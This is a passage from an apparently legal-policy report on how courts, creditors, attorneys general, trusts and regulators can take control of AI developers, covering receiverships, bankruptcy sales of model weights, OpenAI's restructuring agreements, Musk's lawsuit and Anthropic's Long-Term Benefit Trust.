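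A receivership ends with a discharge. The receiver files a final account, the judge approves the fees and payments, and any remaining property goes back to its owners. Uncle Nearest is still in receivership. In May 2026 the judge refused to end it, and the company's founder, Weaver, appealed. In October he also refused to block a sale during her appeal. The Daily Pour's *Uncle Nearest Whiskey Saga Takes Another Turn* reported that he found she had shown neither irreparable harm nor a strong chance of winning. Her claim of irreparable harm failed partly because she made it before anyone had signed a sale agreement.

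### Monitors and limited receivers

Judges usually try a less intrusive measure before appointing a receiver, such as a monitor, who can inspect a company's books and report to the judge but cannot run the business. In 2022 a New York judge appointed a retired federal judge, Barbara Jones, to monitor the Trump Organization's finances during the state's fraud suit. The following year he ordered that receivers dissolve several of its companies. An appeal court suspended that order, and in 2024 the judge withdrew it and kept the monitor.

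A judge can also appoint a receiver for just one asset. If a landlord defaults on the mortgage for an office building, a receiver might take over that building, collect the rent and pay the insurance while the landlord's other businesses carry on as before.

In most disputes, a monitor or a limited receiver would suit an AI developer better than a full receivership. A monitor could report on who had copied the weights and whether the company was still paying its security staff. A limited receiver could hold only the weights and the accounts that give access to them. Neither would have to decide what to train next, which few professional receivers know how to do.

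### Who can put a company into bankruptcy

Managers under pressure from a lender often file for bankruptcy because the filing automatically halts most lawsuits and debt collection. Weaver tried this on 17 March 2026, seven months after losing control of Uncle Nearest. The court dismissed the bankruptcy cases two days later.

Weaver's lawyers argued that a receivership does not by itself take away a company's right to seek bankruptcy protection. The court agreed that this was the general rule, but Uncle Nearest's receivership order was unusual because it had transferred all corporate decision-making to the receiver, Young. The order expressly let Young file for bankruptcy on the company's behalf, and Weaver no longer had the authority to do so.

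The share structures that AI developers use to keep outsiders out would not protect them from an order like Uncle Nearest's. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the vote and its trust elects most of the board, but those rights only determine who the directors are, and such an order takes away the directors' powers. Weaver was still the largest shareholder and still controlled most of the board's votes, as Black Enterprise's *Investor Group Looks To Buyout Uncle Nearest $108M Loan* noted, but this did not help her.

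The ruling is not binding on other courts, and Weaver has appealed it. She had also signed the original receivership order, according to VinePair, which made it harder for her to dispute its terms. DLA Piper advises creditors who want the same result to ask for it explicitly when they apply for a receiver. A court would still need a reason to put a receiver in charge of the developer, and lenders have little basis for requesting one if the company is solvent and paying them.

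### Delaware's custodians and receivers

Delaware law has separate procedures for companies whose owners cannot agree and companies that cannot pay. Any shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to appoint a custodian in three situations:

- the shareholders are so divided that they have failed to elect new directors when the old ones' terms expired;
- the directors are so divided that they cannot reach a required vote, the shareholders cannot break the deadlock, and the business faces irreparable injury as a result;
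- the company has abandoned its business without taking steps to wind itself up.

A custodian normally keeps the business going and may liquidate it only if the court says so. But the court can also order a sale, even of a profitable company. In 2015 a Delaware court ordered the sale of TransPerfect, a profitable translation company, because its two co-founders could not agree on how to run it. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the order in 2017, and one founder eventually bought out the other.

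If the company is insolvent, a creditor or a shareholder can ask the same court for a receiver to take charge of its assets.

A deadlock is unlikely at a developer with an odd number of directors. Anthropic's board has seven seats, so it can nearly always reach a majority even if the directors elected by the trust disagree with the rest. A dispute over whether to release a model would not be a deadlock if one side had enough votes to decide it.

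### When a trustee replaces the managers

American companies usually restructure under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which leaves the existing managers in charge. The company is then called a debtor in possession. Under Section 1104, creditors, shareholders and other interested parties can ask the judge to replace the managers with a trustee. So can the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases.

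One ground for appointing a trustee is "cause", which includes fraud, dishonesty, incompetence and gross mismanagement, whether before or after the bankruptcy filing. The other is that a trustee would serve the interests of creditors, shareholders and the estate (everything the bankrupt company owns). In Delaware bankruptcies, the applicant needs clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard that reflects a strong presumption in favour of keeping the managers.

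The word "includes" means the list of causes is not complete, but all four listed causes concern how well or honestly the managers have run the company. A board might be guilty of gross mismanagement if it carelessly let its weights leak, but probably not if it carefully built a dangerous model and protected it well.

A judge can instead appoint an examiner, who investigates the company and reports on it but does not run it. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware held that the judge in the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had to appoint one because the US Trustee had asked and FTX's debts exceeded a statutory threshold of $5 million. If an AI developer went bankrupt, an examiner's report could be the first detailed public account of what its managers knew about a model.

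In Chapter 7, the procedure for liquidating a company, a trustee takes over automatically. Creditors can force a company into either Chapter 7 or Chapter 11, the procedure for reorganizing it. Three creditors with undisputed claims totaling roughly $21,000 can do so if the company is generally failing to pay its debts. Any large developer has plenty of creditors who are owed that much, so its main protection is being able to pay its debts.

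### Lending against chips and model weights

A loan secured on chips works much like a loan secured on other equipment. The borrower signs an agreement that describes the collateral, and the lender files a public notice so that its claim ranks ahead of later ones. If the borrower defaults, the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted with small variations, lets the lender take the equipment without going to court if it can do so without breaching the peace. The lender can also disable the equipment and sell it on site. The sale must be commercially reasonable, and any surplus goes back to the borrower. In practice, a lender would need the operator's cooperation or a court order to remove racks of chips from a guarded data centre.

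The borrower is often a cloud company. In 2023 CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers, borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips. If a cloud company defaulted on such a loan, its lender might take over chips that a developer was renting, even if the developer had paid every bill. But the lender would usually want to keep collecting the rent.

Chips lose value quickly, which can give a lender power before the borrower has missed a payment. Suppose a developer borrows $8 billion against chips worth $10 billion, and the agreement, like Uncle Nearest's, limits the loan to a share of the collateral's value, here 80%. A new generation of chips then cuts the value of the old ones to $7 billion. The limit falls to $5.6 billion, and the developer must repay $2.4 billion at once or negotiate. The lender can then ask for weekly reports, a new director or a say in spending, as Farm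 Credit did.

Taking the chips would not give the lender the weights. A chip's working memory empties when the power goes off, and the developer would still own the weights stored on any disks the lender removed.

A lender can also take a claim on the weights, but enforcing it is more complicated. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* says the law protects weights mainly as trade secrets, if at all, and warns lenders that weights may not fit the standard descriptions of collateral. The lender would need the developer to hand over a copy and stop using its own. The lender would also have to keep the weights secret during the sale, because a trade secret loses most of its value once every bidder has seen it.

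Lenders can sell their loans, so the lender that a developer chose may not be the one that enforces the debt. An investor group offered to buy Uncle Nearest's $108 million loan to speed up the sale of the company. Someone who wanted influence over a struggling AI developer could likewise buy its debt, without buying any shares.

A bankruptcy filing stops a lender from repossessing its collateral, but the lender can ask the judge to lift the freeze if the collateral is losing value and the lender isn't protected against the loss. The lender can also bid for the collateral with the debt it is owed instead of cash, and it becomes the owner if nobody bids more. *WeAre8 Seeks OK For Dec. Auction With $1.2M Baseline Bid* (Archer, 2026) reports that the provider of bankruptcy financing to WeAre8, an AI-moderated social network, made an opening bid of this kind worth $1.2 million.

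### The AI companies that have failed so far

No frontier developer has been through a receivership or bankruptcy. The closest case was the bankruptcy of FTX, which had bought almost 8% of Anthropic. FTX's estate sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, and Anthropic continued to operate as before.

Smaller AI companies have failed. The parent of Builder.ai, which sold software for making apps, entered Chapter 7 bankruptcy in June 2025. The case was largely about allegations that the company had exaggerated its AI, so it settled little about how courts should treat a real model.

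The bankruptcy of Character.AI is much more informative. The company, which runs a platform where people talk to AI characters, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. On 2 December it named the winning bidders in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave, is to buy the platform, brand and AI models. Disney is to get a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of the intellectual property for $20 million. Smirks and Pangs will pay $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*, and other benefits bring its bid to about $32 million.

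Neither sale is final. The judge has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the attorneys general who oppose the sales have asked for a week's delay. The court's privacy ombudsman joined their request (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

Disney had already hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and expected to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. That is nine times the price of its licence and four times the combined cash price of both sales. State officials complained that the hiring had made the company less attractive to other bidders. A trustee or receiver who took over a developer could lose its staff in the same way.

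### Who would get a frontier developer's weights

A frontier developer would probably have to lose investors' confidence before it ran out of money. Anthropic, for instance, has almost twice the cash and short-term investments it needs to cover its commitments due within a year. If a developer went bankrupt, its model weights would become part of the estate. The existing managers would keep control of them unless the judge appointed a trustee.

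Creditors would split the money from a sale, or perhaps receive shares in a reorganised company, but would not receive copies of the developer's models. Compute suppliers would have the most influence among unsecured creditors, because a developer can cancel contracts in bankruptcy and the supplier then has a claim for its losses. Anthropic has committed so much to compute that its suppliers' claims could be far larger than everyone else's, though contracts that either side can end early would produce much smaller claims. The largest unsecured creditors normally sit on an official committee that negotiates over the company's future.

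Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a company in bankruptcy sell its assets, including model weights, with the judge's approval and usually free of existing debts. Almost anyone who can pay could buy them, although a foreign buyer might also need national-security clearance. When the satirical news site The Onion tried to buy Infowars and relaunch it with a gun-safety group, the judge rejected the bid because of concerns about the auction, not because of The Onion's plans for the site. In principle, a charity could buy a failed developer's weights to delete them, if it outbid the companies that wanted to use them.

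A buyer might get less than it expected. Existing licensees can generally keep their rights to a bankrupt company's intellectual property, so Microsoft could probably keep using the OpenAI technology that its licence covers. The developer may also be unable to transfer its own data and software licences without the licensor's consent, and under the rule that applies in both Delaware and California, it may not even be able to keep some of them. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, has the fullest discussion of these contracts, but it covers companies that build on somebody else's model and deliberately leaves out those that develop and sell their own.

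If a publisher withdraws its data licence when the developer fails, it is unclear whether a buyer may still use a model trained on that data. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* (2026) notes that no court has decided this. A sale order can protect the buyer from claims over what the developer did, but the buyer's own use of the model may be a new infringement. This uncertainty would lower the price and might deter cautious buyers more than reckless ones.

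If nobody wanted the weights, a trustee could normally abandon them as worthless. The Supreme Court limited that power in 1986, in a case about a site contaminated with toxic oil. It held that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law that protects public health or safety from identified hazards. This exception would apply to model weights only if a state had such a law covering them. Security is a more immediate worry, because a company that is short of cash may already have dismissed the people who guarded the weights.

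### What a buyer would have to honour

A bankrupt company can sell personal data in breach of the privacy policy it had when it filed only if an independent privacy ombudsman has reviewed the sale and the judge finds that no one has shown the sale would break the law. The ombudsman advises the judge but cannot veto the sale. In the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe, the court held that state privacy laws still applied to the sale of customers' data. It also considered only the formal privacy policy, not everything the company had said on its website over the years, which makes it easier for a seller to avoid informal promises it made elsewhere.

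Both sides in the Character.AI case have relied on the company's policy. The company had told users that it did not sell their personal information for money, but its policy also allowed it to disclose their data when selling the business. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale that included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. They argued that a bankrupt company must still manage its property as state law requires, as *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information* (Athrappully, 2026) explains. The court appointed an ombudsman, and the deal that emerged from the auction excludes all under-18 accounts and data. The objectors seem to have won this valuable exclusion before the judge had ruled on the sale. It did not obviously deter the buyer, whose cash offer rose from $10 million to $24.7 million.

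Safety commitments have much weaker protection, because someone who buys a company's assets does not automatically take on its voluntary policies. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of Character.AI's platform and user data. The standard sale contract that the company then filed included none of them and transferred the assets "as is" (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The company had voluntarily restricted minors' use of some features, and Alaska's acting attorney general warned that a buyer could reverse those limits (Alaska Native News, *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*). Character.AI's press release describes the buyer as committed to high safety standards, but that does not make those standards a condition of the sale.

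The buyer must obey the same laws as any other operator. According to Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states*, chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut take effect on 1 January 2027, the day after Character.AI expects to complete the sales.

The form of a sale would affect whether a frontier developer's governance commitments survive. Anthropic's public-benefit purpose is part of its corporate charter, and its trust's power to elect directors comes from a share in the company. If the company reorganised under new owners, its charter could survive, although creditors might insist on changing it. If it sold the weights to another company, neither the purpose nor the trust would bind the buyer, which could also drop Anthropic's usage rules and testing policies unless a law, a contract or the judge's sale order required them.

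Bankruptcy law provides no safety ombudsman to ask for such terms. A regulator or attorney general would have to request them, as the states did over privacy. Creditors would have reason to resist any condition that reduced what they were paid.

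## Attorneys general, donors and trustees: charitable assets and outside control by charter

A bankrupt developer's creditors can resist safety conditions because the developer's property has to go toward repaying them. Charitable assets, by contrast, have to serve a stated public purpose, and a state attorney general can go to court to protect that purpose. OpenAI began as a charity and a charity still controls it, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California have a say in its affairs that they do not have in Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's.

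### Why a charity answers to the state

Shareholders have a reason to watch a company's directors, because they lose money if the directors misuse its property. A charity has no shareholders, and its directors cannot share out its profits. The people it is supposed to help are often too numerous or too vaguely described to sue, so the states let the attorney general sue on their behalf. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

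An attorney general can sue over charitable assets without showing a personal injury, the requirement that defeated the collider's opponents. The assets stay charitable when they change form, so a charity that sells a building must spend the proceeds on its purpose, and a charity that transfers its business to a for-profit company must get fair value for it.

Moving the charity's legal home to another state does not necessarily end this supervision. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, California's charity law also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation headquartered in San Francisco, so it answers to both states.

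An attorney general usually starts with a charity's accounts, because the charity has to file regular reports and officials can demand more documents if the reports look wrong. An attorney general who finds a breach of duty can sue to remove directors, recover money from them, return property to the charity or block a transaction. In bad cases, the attorney general can ask the court to appoint a receiver or dissolve the charity.

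Judges do not readily grant every remedy an attorney general requests. New York's attorney general sued the National Rifle Association, a New York nonprofit, in 2020 over its executives' spending and asked the court to dissolve it. The judge dismissed the request for dissolution in 2022. In 2024 a jury found that the association's former leader, Wayne LaPierre, owed it about $4.4 million. The judge barred him from paid office there for ten years but declined to appoint an outside monitor.

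The closest precedent for OpenAI is from 2002, when the charitable trust behind the Milton Hershey School in Pennsylvania tried to sell its controlling stake in the chocolate company Hershey. The state's attorney general objected that a sale would harm the surrounding community, and a court blocked the sale while the case continued. The trustees then turned down a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley. The attorney general had no power over Hershey itself, but could control what the charity did with its stake.

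The same distinction would limit a receiver at OpenAI. Unlike a campaigner, an attorney general could show the required interest in the property, because the attorney general represents the people for whom the charity holds it. But the nonprofit mainly holds shares and the rights attached to them, while the company runs the models, so a receiver for the nonprofit would not take possession of the model weights. If the court's order transferred the power to choose the company's directors, however, the receiver could choose the people who control the weights.

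### What California and Delaware obtained

OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, capped its investors' profits and left the nonprofit in charge. In December 2024 it proposed to separate the subsidiary from the nonprofit. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation and run the business, while the nonprofit would hold a minority stake and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

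Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October, when OpenAI's intentions first became known. Her office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said the petition contained serious misconceptions about the company's charitable focus. By then the company had dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit from control, after pressure from both attorneys general.

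On 27 and 28 October 2025 the two states agreed not to object to a revised plan. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $130 billion. It also received Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them.

The California Attorney General's agreement sets out these rights in the most detail. For each of the company's main decisions, the table shows what the nonprofit can do and what the state gets.

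| Decision | The nonprofit's power | The attorney general's right under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the company's directors | Appoints all of them and can remove them | None |
| Releasing a model | Can halt it through its safety committee | Notice of material changes to the committee's authority |
| Changing the company's mission | Can refuse | 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents |
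| Transferring control of the company | Can refuse | 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents |
| Selling material assets | Can refuse | None, unless the sale also transfers control |
| Moving headquarters out of California | Can refuse | 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents |

Under the agreement's terms in the row on asset sales, nobody would have to warn the attorney general before OpenAI agreed to sell its model weights to another company, though the nonprofit would probably have to approve the sale. California might hear of the plan anyway, because the company's senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to do so twice a year.

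The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model falls within the risk thresholds that would normally permit release. It therefore does not have to prove that anyone broke a rule, which makes its standard much easier to meet than any test for an injunction. The committee also reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys its models and can require changes to reduce a risk. Both states required that the committee remain part of the nonprofit and that its chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, stay off the company's board.

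It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run. California's agreement refers to the "processes and practices" of model development, but the explicit power to halt covers "the release of models or AI systems". That power might therefore not cover a dangerous model that OpenAI used only internally. The committee's full powers are set out in a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI had not published by November 2025, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

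An unusual rule also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests, when they decide a safety or security issue. On other issues they can balance the two, as directors of other public benefit corporations do. The rule protects a delay on safety grounds even more firmly than the business judgment rule does.

### How the states can enforce the terms

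Neither attorney general can halt a model by issuing an order. The California Attorney General's agreement sets no fines and lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it. Disputes under it go to the state court in San Francisco. The 21 days' notice gives the state time to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense and ask a judge to block the deal, but no power to veto it.

Only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to the agreement, so members of the public cannot sue under it. The state would normally sue the nonprofit for failing to use its rights over the company. Not For Private Gain argues that an attorney general could in principle intervene if the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. But a judge would want evidence of those reasons, and would probably defer to a committee that had studied the tests and decided in good faith.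 The group therefore wants the states to require the committee to record its decisions in writing as it makes them.

California based its decision on what OpenAI told it and reserved all its rights. If OpenAI withheld something material, the promise not to object would no longer hold. The agreement also does not affect other litigation, including the states' consumer-protection suits, which rest on different law.

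### Whether the nonprofit really controls the company

The nonprofit and the company have nearly the same directors. When the restructuring closed, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's. The states gave the nonprofit a year to have a second director who isn't on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. The states responded to the overlap with annual training in the directors' separate duties, which seems a weak remedy because the directors would still have to overrule themselves.

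Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. They cannot choose the replacements, but *Not For Private Gain* points out that they could remove directors who seemed too attached to the mission.

The nonprofit also lost its claim to profits above the old caps. In return it received a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. From a starting valuation of about $500 billion, a tenfold rise would value the company at roughly $5 trillion, before counting any new shares. A large bonus for rapid growth gives the nonprofit a reason to approve a profitable model, and the group worries that this could bias the safety committee.

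Even so, Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the restructuring and includes a former OpenAI employee, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal, under which the states would have lost almost all oversight of the business. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware defended the deal in *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), arguing that it keeps a nonprofit in control while giving the company the flexibility to compete.

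The strongest reason for doubt comes from November 2023, when the nonprofit last used its full powers and its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The directors' legal right to dismiss him made little difference. The safety committee is in a better position, since halting one release is less drastic than removing a chief executive, but it could face the same pressure if a halt threatened the value of everybody's shares.

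### Musk's lawsuit and the limits of a donor's claim

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original mission himself. He helped found the nonprofit in 2015, donated about $38 million by the figure used at trial, and left its board in 2018. He started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in federal court, alleging that they had taken his money for a charity and used it to build a business for private gain. His amended complaint that November had 26 claims and added Microsoft as a defendant, which he accused of helping.

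Donors usually cannot sue over money they have given away, so Musk first had to show that he could. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning property that the recipient must use for a particular charitable purpose, and that he could enforce it as the trust's founder. OpenAI denied that any such trust existed. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) reports that the two sides were still arguing about this at trial in April 2026, when they filed briefs on whether OpenAI had "solicited" the donations within the meaning of a statute Musk relied on.

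### What the judge said about irreparable harm

Musk, xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI and Microsoft from discouraging investment in competitors, sharing directors or sensitive information, converting the nonprofit or moving its assets, and doing business with companies in which the defendants had a financial interest. The case went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. She refused all four requests on 4 March 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

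The judge called it a "toss-up" whether Musk would win on the conversion. There was no contract or gift document, only emails and social media posts. In September 2017, for instance, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to remaining a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. The judge found the emails highly suggestive but not enough, partly because OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit company.

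Musk did better on the other parts of the test. Judge Gonzalez Rogers agreed that significant and irreparable harm occurs when the public's money, in the form of donors' tax deductions, funds a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit company. If there was a trust, she added, an injunction would serve the public interest and the balance of hardships would favour Musk, provided the case moved quickly. Under the Ninth Circuit's sliding scale, a toss-up might have counted as a "serious question". Gonzalez Rogers quoted that version of the test but still required Musk to show that he was likely to win.

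The judge recognised irreparable harm to the public. At the hearing in February she had called it a "stretch" to claim irreparable harm to Musk himself, Fortune (2025) reported. Less than a week later, he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets, and the judge noted that the offer undermined his claim of irreparable harm. xAI also failed on this point, because it had raised more than $11 billion despite OpenAI's alleged pressure on investors. An attorney general seeking the same order would have no competing business and would not need to show a private injury.

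The order also shows how firmly the law reserves some claims for the state. California lets only a few people sue over self-dealing by a charity's directors: the attorney general, the charity itself, its current members, directors and officers, and anyone the attorney general authorises. Musk and Zilis were former members, which did not give them the right to sue. They had asked Attorney General Bonta for authorisation but he had not answered, so the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim.

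### The remedies that Musk wanted

Gonzalez Rogers offered an early trial on the conversion because of the public interest in it. In January 2026 she let four claims against OpenAI and one against Microsoft go forward, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026). Before the trial opened in Oakland in late April, Musk narrowed the case against OpenAI to breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit).

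If Musk had won, the judge would have ruled on three remedies. The first was disgorgement, an order to give up wrongful gains, though reports of the amount vary. Musk's expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gave $150 billion, which would have gone to a charitable trust and not to Musk. SiliconANGLE (2026) put the maximum at $180 billion. The other two remedies were removing Altman and Brockman from their posts and undoing the restructuring.

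Together these remedies would have given a court more influence over a leading developer than any outsider has yet had. They would also have been difficult to carry out, because the restructuring was complete, two attorneys general had agreed not to oppose it, and new investors had bought shares in the company it created.

### A verdict about the calendar

The judge never had to choose, because on 18 May 2026 the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so its finding did not bind the judge, but she adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The remedies hearing had begun while the jury deliberated. Musk's expert had been testifying for an hour when the clerk interrupted with news of the verdict, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

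Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. He argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed its profit caps. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that it had openly set up the for-profit in 2019. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to dismiss the case as too late because the timing depended on disputed facts. The finding that Musk sued too late is therefore hard for him to overturn, since appeals courts rarely reverse findings of fact, and she said in court that substantial evidence supported this one.

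Time limits also make an attorney general a more formidable opponent than a donor. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets, so a claim about the 2019 for-profit would still have been in time in 2026. However, Bonta's promise not to object to the later restructuring would make such a suit awkward.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, arguing that the result would encourage people to loot charities, The American Bazaar reported. He could not appeal immediately because a party normally has to wait until the judge has decided every claim, and the verdict covered only the first phase of the lawsuit. Competition and false-advertising claims against OpenAI and Microsoft remain, as do OpenAI's counterclaims. On 19 May Musk asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims so that he could appeal sooner. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, which follows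 the case to 10 August 2026, reports that the judge had not entered one and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The judge had also appointed a mediator in July to try to settle the whole dispute.

Nobody has therefore decided whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI broke it, or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves unfairly. It is also unclear whether a court would remove a developer's executives or dismantle its structure at a donor's request. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict substantive because it meant that Musk had held the claims back as a weapon against a competitor, but the jurors were not asked about his motives. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that private individuals are unreliable enforcers of a nonprofit's obligations. Few donors could have afforded this case, and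 Musk, who could, owned a rival company.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has never been a charity. Its founders wanted some protection against commercial pressure, so in 2023 the company announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trustees serve one-year terms, choose their own successors, and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove part of the board. The number of seats they fill grew in stages, and directors they had chosen became a majority of the board in April 2026.

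Anthropic's trust has no equivalent of OpenAI's safety committee and cannot halt a model, so the trustees have to work through the directors they elect. Those directors owe their duties to Anthropic and must balance its public purpose with the shareholders' interests. A director could ignore the trustees' views on a launch without breaking any rule, though the trustees could replace that director. The trustees also receive notice of some major corporate actions.

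The trustees can agree changes to the arrangement with the board or the shareholders. From the start, Anthropic also gave a large enough majority of shareholders the power to change the trust without the trustees' consent, in case the experiment went wrong. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, objected that the company had not published how large that majority had to be, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust had any real power. The commentator thezvi read the share prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust, which suggests that the concern was reasonable.

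The agreement governing Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust lets the company sue to enforce it, as well as groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but gives the public no such right. An attorney general might argue that a trust for humanity's long-term benefit is charitable and therefore subject to state supervision. Even if a judge agreed, the trust owns only its special share, so the state could only hold the trustees to their duties in using it.

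Defenders of the trust can reply that it needs insiders' support. OpenAI's board had complete legal control in 2023 and lost because the staff sided with Altman. A body that the founders designed and accepted may have more influence in practice than one that outsiders imposed. Anthropic's trustees also cannot profit from a launch, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit owns a large part of the company it supervises. But this argument works only while founders and trustees agree. If they disagreed over a dangerous model, OpenAI's nonprofit would have a state official who could sue to uphold its mission, while Anthropic's trustees would have no such official.

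### What selling shares to the public changes

In May 2026, OpenAI was preparing to list on the stock market at the end of the year, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. A listing would not cancel the nonprofit's Class N shares, and the company could not remove its mission from its charter without the nonprofit's consent. The listing would probably not trigger the 21 days' notice as long as the nonprofit kept control.

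Selling new shares would, however, make it easier for investors to remove directors. Suppose every share has one vote and everybody votes. If the nonprofit has 26% of the shares, the other shareholders have 74%, and they need about 90% of their votes to reach the two-thirds required for a removal. If new shares reduced the nonprofit's stake to 15%, they would need about 78%. The nonprofit would still appoint the replacements.

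At Anthropic, the founders' special share prevents this. But the founders would have trouble rewriting the charter alone, because under Delaware law an amendment has to start with the board, and the trust elects a majority of the board. The employees' position is less stable because they can eventually sell their shares. Votes that might have helped to overrule or protect the trust would then pass to investors with no connection to the company.

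A listing also lets far more shareholders sue. In Delaware, a shareholder who claims that a public benefit corporation's directors have failed to balance profit and purpose normally needs 2% of the shares. At a valuation of $2 trillion, that is $40 billion. Once the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough, which a foundation, a pension fund or a group of wealthy campaigners could buy. The claim would still be hard to win, because Delaware protects these balancing decisions much as the business judgment rule protects other board decisions. An investor who thought Anthropic had been too cautious could bring the same suit.

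## Regulators' orders to suspend, recall or delete an AI system

Unlike attorneys general and shareholders, a regulator with the right statutory authority can order a developer to stop without first persuading a judge.

### Who has to go to court

When an outsider asks a court for an injunction against a company, the activity normally continues until the judge decides. When a regulator orders the company to stop, the company has to go to court to restart. If it wants a quick ruling, it must show that it will probably win and will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, which is usually what the outsider would have to show. Lost money usually doesn't count as irreparable harm, but many judges count money lost to an unlawful federal order because the federal government is generally immune from claims for lost profits.

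Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, a judge can cancel an order that goes beyond the agency's statute or is arbitrary and capricious, meaning roughly that the agency ignored something important or did not explain its choice. The judge does not decide afresh whether the product is dangerous. A careful agency can usually avoid being found arbitrary and capricious. Challenges to an agency's statutory authority have become a more serious threat since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. An agency that relied on a broad reading of an old statute to cover AI would face that risk.

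The US Constitution normally entitles a company to a hearing before the government takes its property. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed the hearing to come afterwards, in a case about Chicago inspectors who wanted to destroy poultry they considered rotten. Legislatures have granted this kind of emergency power unevenly. Perez points to the Clean Air Act, under which the environmental regulator normally has to sue but can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, when suing is impracticable.

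### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

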